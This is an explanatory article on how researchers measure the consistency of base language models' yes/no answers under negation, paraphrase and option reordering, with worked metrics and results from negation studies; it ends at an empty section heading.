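# Consistency of base-model yes/no judgments under negation, paraphrase and option reordering

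## What counts as a yes/no judgment from a base model?

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions or behave as an assistant. Pretraining consists entirely of predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, over an enormous body of text. Most people never use a base model. The chatbots they know are post-trained models, which are base models that a developer has trained further on example dialogues, preferences or rewards.

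Researchers study base models partly to learn which opinions and beliefs the models have picked up from pretraining text. A common method is to pose a yes/no question and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no". The results can be contradictory. A base model may favour "yes" for both a statement and its negation, or switch sides when researchers reword the statement or reorder the options. Whether there is still an opinion to measure despite these contradictions depends first on what a base model's "yes" means.

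### A text predictor facing a question

A base model is not trained specifically to answer questions. OpenAI made this point in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which presented InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its base model GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of Internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the output might be about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the model treats the request as "text on a random webpage". On a webpage, an answer often follows a question, but another question may follow if the page is an exam sheet, or a reader may complain about the question. A base model assigns some probability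 to each of these continuations.

Base models vary a lot in how strongly they lean towards answering a question rather than continuing the text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template or other added text, and had another model sort the outputs into answers and continuations. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while the Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the researchers put the question in a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained on texts that joined questions with their answers, which would make the Qwen2.5 models behave partly like post-trained models before any post-training.

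"Base" refers to a stage of training, so a base model may still have seen assistant-style text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises a similar concern that the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may include other language models' output, and it treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as less affected.

Because base models lack the habit of answering questions, researchers usually write a text whose natural continuation is the thing they want to measure. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of chatbots, had the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B complete openings in which a speaker begins to describe itself. The text for a yes/no judgment is shorter and consists of a question, a line break and the word "Answer:".

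### One measurement, step by step

Suppose a researcher writes "Question: Is eating meat wrong?" on one line and "Answer:" on the next, and feeds this to a base model. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, but doesn't have to generate any text. The researcher looks up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and divides each by their sum. The results, which add up to one, are the answer probabilities.

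In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this the de facto standard for surveying language models. They used it to ask 43 models, both base and post-trained, 25 questions from a US census survey. In their version, they listed the options under letters ("A.", "B." and so on) and measured the probability of each letter.

Many studies convert the pair of probabilities into a single number, the log-odds:

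$$\text{log-odds} = \ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

Log-odds of zero mean no preference. An answer probability of 0.75 for "yes" gives ln 3, or about 1.1, and 0.25 gives about −1.1. The scale is useful near 0 and 1, where probabilities bunch up. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04. Log-odds are also close to what the model computes. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities, and the difference between two logits is exactly the log-odds of the two tokens. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses this difference for that reason.

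The log-odds take no account of any other token, and neither do the rescaled probabilities. That is convenient, and it is also where the method can go badly wrong. Here are two invented models that have read the question about meat:

| | "Yes" | "No" | All other tokens | Answer mass | "Yes" after rescaling | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
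| Model 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 1.1 |

After rescaling, the two are indistinguishable, and a researcher could report 75% support for the claim from both. But Model 2's figure is calculated from only 4% of its probability, and the other 96% went to continuations that the researcher didn't examine.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) defines answer mass as the sum of the probabilities of all permitted answers, before any rescaling, and shows when the remaining probability can matter. Some of that remainder may belong to other ways of giving the same answers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that "PC" takes probability away from "computer" when only "computer" is on the list. Suppose Model 2 gives 0.05 to "Not", as the start of "Not really", and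 0.01 to "Absolutely". Counting these brings the "no" side to 0.06 and the "yes" side to 0.04, so the share in favour falls from 75% to 40%.

Wiegreffe and colleagues derive a simple safety condition. Synonyms cannot change which answer wins as long as

$$1 - \text{answer mass} < P(\text{top answer}) - P(\text{second answer})$$

using the probabilities before rescaling. Model 1 passes easily, with 0.04 against a gap of 0.48. Model 2 has 0.96 against a gap of 0.02, so its winner could be an accident of which words the researcher chose to look up.

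Listing the options in the prompt raises the answer mass even when the question is left out. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested three base and three post-trained models on questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The options alone raised the average answer mass from 0% to 67%, and adding the question raised it by only about three percentage points more. Two of the base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, scored best with the prompt format that gave them the least answer mass. A high answer mass is worth requiring because it shows that the model has picked up the format, but it doesn't show whether the letter reflects an opinion.

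The choice of answer token also affects measured accuracy. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat "A" and "A" with a space in front as different tokens, so a model gives them separate probabilities. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares accuracy using each version on 15 models, base and post-trained, and reports differences of up to 11%. For the base model Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the gap was smaller, 61.5% against 63.9%.

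*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained versions, uses a more careful method. It sums the probabilities of each answer's spellings with and without the space, and averages the log-odds over both orders of the options. It also excludes from its statistical comparisons any condition with an answer mass below 30%. Two Gemma 3 base models fell below that threshold on negated statements.

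### Three changes to one statement

A model has a stance if it tends to favour the same side of a proposition even when the wording and format change. A single reading, however careful, can't show this, so researchers change the question and check whether the answer responds as it should. They mainly use three changes. Suppose a model gives "yes" an answer probability of 0.75 when the prompt asks whether the statement "Eating meat is wrong" is correct.

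The first change negates the statement to give "Eating meat is not wrong." Exactly one of the two statements holds, so the answer should reverse. The two probabilities of "yes" should also add up to one, which is the requirement that *Beyond Calibration* (2026) applies to pairs of this kind. A consistent model that gives the original statement 0.75 therefore gives the negated one 0.25. In log-odds, the value changes sign, from 1.1 to −1.1. A model that gives 0.75 and then 0.45 reverses its answer but still breaks the rule, because the probabilities add up to 1.20.

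Adding "not" to a claim does not always produce its negation. Someone who thinks cities may choose whether to ban cars can consistently reject both "Cities should ban cars" and "Cities should not ban cars". But they cannot consistently reject both "Banning cars is wrong" and "Banning cars is not wrong", provided "wrong" means the same thing in both.

The second change is paraphrase. "It is wrong to eat meat" makes the same claim in other words, so the probability should stay at 0.75. The difficulty for the researcher is deciding what counts as the same claim. "Eating meat is immoral" probably counts, but "People who eat meat are bad" is a different claim, so a model can answer those two differently without being inconsistent.

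The third change, option reordering, keeps the statement the same and swaps the answer options. When "A" stands for "Yes" and "B" for "No", the model in the example gives "A" a probability of 0.75. After the swap, "A" stands for "No" and "B" for "Yes", so a consistent model gives "B" 0.75. A model that gives "A" 0.75 both times has favored "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in the other. This is a response bias, a preference for an answer word, letter or position regardless of the question.

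Studies often combine such changes. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 political statements from European voting advice applications, each in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the meaning inverted. They combined each version with 12 instructions, giving 72 prompts per statement, and sampled 30 text answers to each prompt, whereas the method above uses probabilities. A model that agrees and disagrees about equally often across these prompts scores near zero, even if its individual answers look firm.

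### Questions of fact and questions of value

"The city of Bokaro is in India" is one of the true/false statements in Laubrock's experiments. Anybody can look up the correct answer, whereas "Eating meat is wrong" has no answer key. Negation, paraphrase and option reordering apply to both statements in the same way, but the results support different conclusions.

On questions of fact, consistency can supplement accuracy but is a poor substitute for it. Zhang and Gondara (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two frontier model families (presumably post-trained) on financial questions under many small variations. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of 0.8 or higher, and in more than three quarters of those the model gave the identical wrong answer in every variant. Such errors are easy to find when the correct answers are available, but otherwise they look like reliable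 judgments.

Nobody has the correct answers to questions of value at hand, so consistency is one of the few checks available. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses this approach for systems whose output people can't verify, such as a chess program that plays better than any human or a forecaster of future events. If the true answers for two related inputs must stand in a known relation, a model that violates that relation has made at least one mistake, even if nobody can tell which answer is wrong. This argument assumes that a true answer exists. Philosophers dispute whether there is one about the wrongness of eating meat, so the argument carries over only as an analogy. A contradiction still shows that the two readings can't both express the same stance.

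The two kinds of question also use the probabilities differently, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note. A knowledge test usually scores only the most likely answer, so probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 for "yes" get the same score. In a survey, the distribution is the result, so they are quite different findings. A bias that shifts every probability by 0.2 may leave many scores on a factual test unchanged and still ruin a survey.

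### Why measure before post-training?

Post-trained models give clearer answers, but post-training adds its own opinions and manner of answering, so anyone who wants to know what the pretraining data alone has instilled has to test the base model. Developers also have a practical interest in this, since *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that tendencies from pretraining partly persist through post-training.

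Ceron and colleagues compared the political positions of documents in training corpora with those of models on eight policy issues, including migration and the welfare state. The correlation between a model's positions and those of its main pretraining corpus was 0.92 for the base model OLMo 3 7B and 0.88 for Falcon 2 11B. OLMo 3's later post-trained versions leaned in the same directions. For the older base model Pythia 12B, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the team attributes to the large number of invalid answers. Each correlation covers only eight points and doesn't establish that the data caused the positions. The signal from the base models was also weak. OLMo 3's base version had no statistically significant position on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four.

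## How is consistency measured, and what can a good score hide?

The signals from OLMo 3 and Pythia were weak, and with weak signals the choice of measure can decide whether a model looks consistent. A base model can get a perfect score while ignoring the question. It passes the negation test if it always gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, and the paraphrase test if it always answers "no". Most of the measures in use can be calculated by hand, which makes it easy to see what each one misses.

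### Adding up a statement and its negation

Call a statement S and its negation not-S. The complement discrepancy is the amount by which the two probabilities of "yes" miss a sum of one:

$$\delta = P(\text{yes} \mid S) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not-}S) - 1$$

The signed discrepancy, δ, runs from −1 (a certain "no" to both) to 1 (a certain "yes" to both). The absolute discrepancy, |δ|, runs from 0 to 1. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) uses both measures for small post-trained models that write a probability as their output. The formulas work just as well for answer probabilities, but the probability a model writes down and the probability it gives to a token are different measurements and can differ.

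Signed and absolute discrepancies can have very different averages, because positive and negative signed values cancel. If one pair adds up to 1.4 and another to 0.6, the signed discrepancies are 0.4 and −0.4, which average zero, while the absolute discrepancies average 0.4. On claims that fact-checkers had refuted, the post-trained Qwen3 4B had an average signed discrepancy of 0.02 and an average absolute discrepancy of 0.29. Anyone who saw only the first number would think the model handled negation almost perfectly. The signed average can't serve as a measure of consistency, but it does show whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" overall.

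Errors can also cancel within a single item if the researcher samples answers. Imel and Qi give the example of a model that outputs 0.2 half the time and 0.8 half the time, for both a statement and its negation. Both averages are 0.5, so they add up to one. But a single pair of answers adds up to 0.4, 1.0 or 1.6, and the average absolute difference from one is 0.3. Reading the answer probabilities directly avoids this problem, since each prompt then has only one value.

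### A stance part and a common part

A large discrepancy shows that a pair of answers is incoherent. It doesn't show whether any preference is left underneath. For that, it helps to return to the log-odds of "yes", written L(S) for the statement and L(not-S) for its negation, and to take half their difference and half their sum:

$$\text{stance part} = \frac{L(S) - L(\text{not-}S)}{2} \qquad \text{common part} = \frac{L(S) + L(\text{not-}S)}{2}$$

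The common part contains whatever pushes both answers towards "yes" by the same amount, since that cancels in the difference, and the stance part contains whatever reverses with the negation, since that cancels in the sum. Either part can take any value, positive or negative, but the common part is zero for a perfectly consistent model.

Suppose a model has a stance part of 0.5 and a common part of 1.5. Then L(S) = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 and L(not-S) = 1.5 - 0.5 = 1.0. The model says "yes" to S with probability 0.88 and to not-S with probability 0.73, which sum to 1.61. A researcher who records only the answers would see a contradiction, because both are "yes". Yet the model is more inclined to say "yes" to S than to not-S, and without the common part its log-odds for S would be 0.5, a probability of 0.62.

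A model might instead give "yes" a probability of 0.50 for both. Its log-odds are then zero both times, so both parts are also zero. Its complement discrepancy is zero, a perfect score, compared with 0.61 for the other model, even though it has no preference between "yes" and "no".

It follows algebraically that the probabilities of "yes" to S and to not-S add up to more than one exactly when the common part is positive. The model gives the same answer to both exactly when the common part is larger in absolute value than the stance part. So a moderate habit of saying "yes" can hide a weak stance but not a strong one.

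A strong stance also makes the habit hard to see. Keep the common part at 1.5 and raise the stance part to 5. The log-odds are now 6.5 and −3.5, the probabilities 0.998 and 0.03, and the discrepancy has dropped from 0.61 to 0.03, even though the push towards "yes" is as strong as before. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found this pattern in post-trained frontier models answering questions about moral dilemmas. The bias was widest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it was sure. Huang describes the probability of endorsing one course of action, under two opposed wordings of the question, as

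$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. θ is the model's stance, which Huang estimated separately from numerical ratings, m is the push from the wording, and s is small when the answer switches sharply from one side to the other. The log-odds are θ/s plus or minus m/s, which is the same split again: θ/s is the stance part and m/s the common part.

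The fit shows that near-zero bias can have different causes. GPT-5.4-mini, run without reasoning, was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias, which is good evidence that wording hardly affects it. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. In the fit, its low average came from two large opposing biases, one towards "no" and one towards whichever option came first. A low discrepancy is therefore much stronger evidence that wording hardly affects a model when it comes from questions on which the model is close to undecided.

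Some studies separate judgment from bias using probabilities, with the roles of the sum and the difference swapped. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked post-trained models both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. They converted every answer into support for the same proposition, so half the sum is the judgment and half the difference is the bias. In the example above, support for S is 0.88 in one wording and 0.27 in the other, so the judgment is 0.57 and the bias is 0.31, which is half the signed discrepancy.

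### A habit of "yes" or blindness to "not"?

A common part of 1.5 can have two causes. The model may lean towards "yes" for any input, or it may be too insensitive to "not" and respond to not-S much as it responds to S. In the second case, the 1.5 comes mostly from the content of the statement rather than from the word "yes".

One pair can't separate these explanations. Here are the log-odds of "yes" for two invented models on four statements about the Indian city of Bokaro:

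| Statement | Habit of "yes" | Mostly blind to "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Bokaro is in India | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bokaro is not in India | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bokaro is in China | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Bokaro is not in China | 2.0 | −1.0 |

For India, both models have a stance part of 0.5 and a common part of 1.5. For China, both have a stance part of −0.5, but the common part is 1.5 for the model with the habit and −1.5 for the other. The model with the habit adds the same amount to every sentence. The other gives positive values to sentences that pair Bokaro with India and negative values to sentences that pair it with China, and "not" moves those values closer to zero without changing their sign.

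With a few hundred items, a researcher can check whether the common part changes with the content of the items, which points to blindness, or stays constant, which points to a habit. Real models may well have some of both. The items need to include false statements as well as true ones. If they were all true statements like "Bokaro is in India", the blind model would have a common part of about 1.5 every time, and its blindness would look like a habit.

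Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to decisions about using tools in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* They ask a model whether using a humidifier is wise when a room is very dry, and again when the room is dangerously wet. If a model's judgment doesn't depend on the state of the room, its log-odds of "yes" are the same both times. A model that is merely permissive may also answer "yes" both times, but its log-odds are higher for the dry room.

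### Measures that need an answer key

Because the truth about Bokaro is known, a researcher can also check whether the log-odds move in the right direction. Negation sensitivity, as *How Language Models Process Negation* defines it, is the share of items on which adding a negation does this. For yes/no questions about true statements, it is

$$\text{negation sensitivity} = \text{share of items with } L(\text{not-}S) < L(S)$$

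and for false statements the inequality turns round. The paper itself used sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the log-odds of two completions with and without the negation.

The measure runs from 0 to 1, and random changes would give about 0.5. It checks only whether the stance part has the right sign, regardless of its size or the common part. Both models in the table therefore get a perfect score, although the one that barely responds to "not" gets both of its negated statements wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, showed a similar gap, with a sensitivity of 97% and an accuracy of about 50% on negated prompts.

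Discrimination and criterion come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two kinds of things apart from how readily they say "yes". Let H be the share of true statements that get a "yes", and F the share of false statements that get one. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The standard formulas, which Dong and colleagues also use, are

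$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where d′ is the discrimination and c the criterion. A model that says "yes" to 84% of true statements and 50% of false ones has a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5. A more reluctant model that says "yes" to 50% and 16% also has a d′ of 1, but its c is +0.5. Given equal numbers of true and false statements, both models are right 67% of the time. Accuracy alone would make them look the same, even though they fail in opposite ways.

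The formulas come from a model in which each statement produces some amount of evidence, drawn from one of two bell curves whose centres are d′ apart, and the answer is "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds c. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this model for a recognition-memory task and gives the two rates of "yes" as Φ(d′/2 − c) and Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. Raising c lowers both rates without changing d′.

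In theory, neither number has an upper or lower limit. Laubrock calculates a language model's d′ from its log-odds rather than its final answers, using the probability that a randomly chosen true statement has higher log-odds of "True" than a randomly chosen false one. This works even for a model that gives the same answer to nearly everything. A perfect ordering would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps it at a value that depends on the number of statements (3.64 for 100 pairs and 4.54 for 748). Perfect scores from sets of different sizes can therefore differ.

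A negative d′ means that something in the content must be pulling the answers the wrong way, because a response bias adds the same amount to true and false statements and can't reverse their order. In the table, the model with the habit gives 2.0 to the true negated statement and 1.0 to the false one, which is the right order. The model that is mostly blind to "not" reverses that order, with −1.0 for the true statement and 1.0 for the false one. On negated statements, Laubrock measured a d′ of −0.88 for the base model of Apertus 1.5 8B, which also answered "False" almost every time (c = 3.0).

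The separation between d′ and the criterion is only approximate. Laubrock swapped the answer options in a different task, in which models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. The criterion of base and post-trained models moved by 0.78 on average, and d′ by 0.16. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. A more serious limit for opinion research is that researchers can't calculate any of the three measures without knowing which statements are true. For a statement like "Eating meat is wrong", they can use only the stance part and the common part.

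### Comparing rewordings and option orders

The flip rate measures how often a paraphrase or a reordering changes the answer. Researchers calculate it in two ways. The flip rate over items is the share of items on which the answer changes at least once. The pairwise flip rate, which Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, use for models fine-tuned to choose from a list, compares every version of an item with every other version:

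$$\text{Flip} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\text{pairs of versions of item } n \text{ with different answers}}{\text{all pairs of versions of item } n}$$

N is the number of items. Six versions of a yes/no question make 15 pairs. If one version gets a different answer from the rest, five pairs differ and the item scores 0.33. If the answers split three to three, nine pairs differ and the item scores 0.60, the highest possible value with six versions. The flip rate over items counts these two cases the same, and adding versions can raise it but never lower it. Both rates run from 0 to 1 in principle, but comparing them across studies requires knowing how many versions each study used. With two versions, such as the two orders of "yes" and "no", the two rates are equal.

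Pairwise agreement is one minus the pairwise flip rate. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) applied it to paraphrases such as "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on", checking all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n wordings. They tested BERT and similar models, which had only been pretrained but had learned to fill in a missing word rather than predict the next one.

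Flip rates ignore the size of a change: a move from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a flip, and a move from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full distributions P and P′ instead, by measuring how far each lies from their average M:

$$D_{JS}(P, P') = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, M), \qquad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_a P(a) \log_2 \frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$$

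The sum runs over the permitted answers a. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The small move across the midpoint scores 0.007, and the large move that stays on one side scores 0.17.

For more than two wordings, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) finds the distribution closest to all of them on average, then takes the average distance from it. The paper reports a maximum of about 0.46 when there are two options. The formula above would give 0.31 in that case, and switching to natural logarithms and taking the square root turns this into 0.46. The same divergence, such as 0.2, can therefore represent different levels of consistency in different papers.

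### Consistency without a stance, accuracy or calibration

Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that ignores what the question is about and always gives the most common answer for that type of question. It had 100% pairwise agreement but only 23.1% accuracy. BERT-large had 61.1% agreement and 48.1% accuracy. On a combined score, which counts an item only if every wording gets the correct answer, BERT-large scored 29.5% and the baseline scored 23.1%. No such combined score is available for questions of value, so a constant answer is harder to detect there.

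Flat answers distort the divergence in particular, because they keep it low even when a model's answer changes. If a model's log-odds stay between −0.5 and 0.5, its probabilities stay between 0.38 and 0.62, and the divergence between two wordings can't exceed 0.04, even if the answer flips every time. Moore and colleagues mostly found lower divergences in base models than in post-trained ones, and some of that difference could come from flatter answers. In Laubrock's authorship task, the standard deviation of the log-odds across texts was 0.21 to 0.53 for base models and 0.61 to 2.89 for post-trained models. In 23 of 36 conditions, covering both kinds of model, more than 95% of the texts got the same answer.

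A good safeguard is to compare how much answers vary between wordings with how much they vary between questions. Huang does this for the numerical ratings of the moral dilemmas by calculating the share of variance that lies between dilemmas, which was 0.79 to 0.97 in the post-trained frontier models. A model that gave every dilemma the same rating would have no variance between dilemmas, however stable its ratings were.

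Inconsistency puts a lower bound on a model's error. The Brier loss is the squared difference between a probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. A derivation by Imel and Qi implies that the average loss on a statement and its negation is at least δ²/4, where δ is the discrepancy. A discrepancy of 0.61 therefore means an average loss of at least 0.09, whichever of the two statements is true. A model with zero discrepancy can still be inaccurate. If it gives 0.9 to every false statement and 0.1 to its negation, it is perfectly consistent but always wrong. A model that always gives 0.5 is also perfectly consistent, and its loss is always 0.25.

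Calibration is also distinct from consistency. A model is calibrated if 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other probability. The model that is always wrong is consistent but badly calibrated. A model can also be calibrated but inconsistent. For example, a model might judge ten statements and their negations, giving 0.8 to ten of the twenty sentences, of which eight are true, and 0.2 to the other ten, of which two are true. It is perfectly calibrated, but the first group may contain a statement and its own negation, and the second group may contain another such pair. The probabilities in these two pairs add up to 1.6 and 0.4, when each pair should add up to 1. The signed discrepancies must cancel because exactly half of the twenty sentences are true, so a calibrated model's probabilities average 0.5. Detecting the contradictions therefore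 requires the absolute discrepancy.

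## Do base models answer a statement and its negation differently?

If a base model favours "Bokaro is in India", it should reject "Bokaro is not in India". Some researchers test this by giving the model an unfinished sentence containing "not" and checking which word it predicts next. Others show it a finished sentence and have it choose between "True" and "False". The same base model can do badly on one test and perfectly on the other.

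### Early tests with unfinished sentences

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) built 72 short sentences, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree", from the nouns of a 1983 psychology experiment. The paper compared the probabilities that BERT gave to a true and a false last word. Both sizes of BERT gave the true word the higher probability in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones. After "A robin is not a", the larger model's top two predictions were "robin" and "bird".

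The 1983 experiment measured a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and reflects how well the word fits expectations. By this measure, people also expected "bird" after "A robin is not a", but they can correct this first reaction after thinking about the sentence.

BERT did better on negated sentences that someone might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", where "easy" is true and "difficult" is false. The larger BERT gave the true word a higher probability in all of these sentences, and the smaller one in 87.5%. On stilted sentences such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very", both again scored 0%. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more common in BERT's training data. This part of the test had only 16 items, so it is weak evidence either way.

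Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They inserted "not" or a similar word into 42,867 unfinished statements of fact and gave both versions to BERT and other early pretrained models. The larger BERT model's top prediction was "fly" after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". The researchers also ranked the possible words by probability for each version. The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.85 in most cases, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

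A reviewer doubted that this showed much, because the correlations were high almost everywhere. Two rankings of thousands of words can agree closely just because the same unsuitable words come last in both. Kassner and Schütze responded by comparing affirmative sentences with different answers, such as those about the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. For most groups of facts, those correlations were significantly lower, so changing the person altered the predictions more than adding "not" did.

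They also counted how often the top word stayed the same after negation. This measure is easier to interpret and shows a milder failure. The larger BERT kept its top word in 13% to 54% of cases, depending on the group of facts, excluding birth dates, where the predictions were often nonsense.

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, point out two problems with such tests. A model can register the negation and still predict a well-memorised fact. Also, "A robin is a" has only a few good endings while "A robin is not a" has a huge number, so looking only at the top prediction disadvantages the negated version. Their test puts all the necessary information in the text, for example "Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. She is happy to". They kept only verbs that a model had repeated in the version without "doesn't". Of four models, only the larger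 version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, changed its predictions roughly as it should. All four still often predicted the verb the text had ruled out, so memorised facts can't fully explain the errors.

Kassner and Schütze suspect that pretrained models see too few negated sentences. To investigate, they trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences from its training but only 20% of new ones. Balancing the corpus therefore wasn't enough, but after further training to label sentences as true or false, the model labelled every new sentence correctly. However, it had completed new affirmative sentences just as poorly as negated ones, so the 20% score may reflect difficulty generalising from a tiny artificial corpus more than difficulty with negation.

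### Responding to "not" and still getting it wrong

*How Language Models Process Negation* tested six newer base models, which predict the next token instead of filling in a blank. All have roughly seven billion parameters. The researchers put 162 questions into four templates each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ in a single word, as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and a model is correct if it gives the right one a higher probability. All figures are percentages:

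| Base model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Negation sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, with late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Adding "not" moved the log-odds in the right direction almost every time, but often by too little, so the models still got about half of the negated prompts wrong. Suppose the log-odds of "frog" over "dog" are 4 in the affirmative prompt and 1 in the negated one. "Not" has made "frog" much less likely, but "frog" is still ahead because the common part (2.5) is larger than the stance part (1.5).

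The word "amphibian" is the more likely cause, because it appears in both prompts and is associated with "frog" even after "not". A habit of saying "yes" can't be the cause, because neither answer is "yes". The six models are similar in size, so the results don't show whether larger models do better, a question Truong and colleagues (2023) examined.

The researchers checked whether their choice of answer words affected the result. When they averaged over several right and several wrong answers to each prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose a little, to between 53% and 64%, and negation sensitivity was at least 97% in every model. They also repeated the calculation 500 times with randomly chosen words in place of the answers, and the real answers moved significantly more than the random words.

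Copies of OLMo 2 that its developers released from different points in pretraining suggest that the models' 50% accuracy is not the result of guessing. Accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply, then rose and levelled off, whereas a model that guessed throughout would have stayed near 50%. OLMo 2 was already sensitive to negation at an early stage. A plausible explanation for the drop and later rise is that the model first learned which words go together, which made its answers to negated prompts systematically wrong, and then learned to use "not" well enough to correct some of them.

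### Two competing processes

*How Language Models Process Negation* also traced where the wrong answers come from. The models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In every layer, each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers. Parts of each layer called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the state of a later one. The model makes its prediction from the last token's state.

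In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, "not" takes effect in several steps:

1. In the first few layers, attention heads carry information about "not" to the word "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell almost perfectly from the state at that word whether the prompt is negated.
2. Around layer 14, other heads carry the combined meaning, "not an amphibian", to the last token.
3. Later parts of the network turn this into support for suitable answers.

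The researchers translated the output of the heads in the second step into the words it makes more or less likely. For "not gas", the output favoured "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" it favoured "inland". Another language model labelled the results. It identified alternatives of this kind among the favoured words for more than 80% of the prompts, but identified words for the negated thing itself, such as "Europeans" after "not in Europe", among the suppressed words for only somewhat more than 30%. Llama 3.1 therefore seems to process "not" mainly by promoting an alternative, and to a lesser extent by suppressing what is negated.

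Attention heads a few layers further up, around layer 17, support words that go with "amphibian" regardless of the negation. The researchers tested this by blocking attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each token could draw only on itself and the first token, which carries no content. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, by 8 percentage points for Qwen2.5 up to 21 for Mistral, as the last column of the table shows. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best layer for each model and chose it using the same prompts. Even so, blocking part of a model usually makes it worse, so an improvement in all six is good evidence that late attention was causing errors. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so it wasn't causing all of them.

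The location of attention heads that respond to negation may depend on the test sentences. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found such heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, an early base model. Switching them off weakened the model's response to "not" on the study's own sentences but slightly strengthened it on a second dataset.

### Judging finished statements

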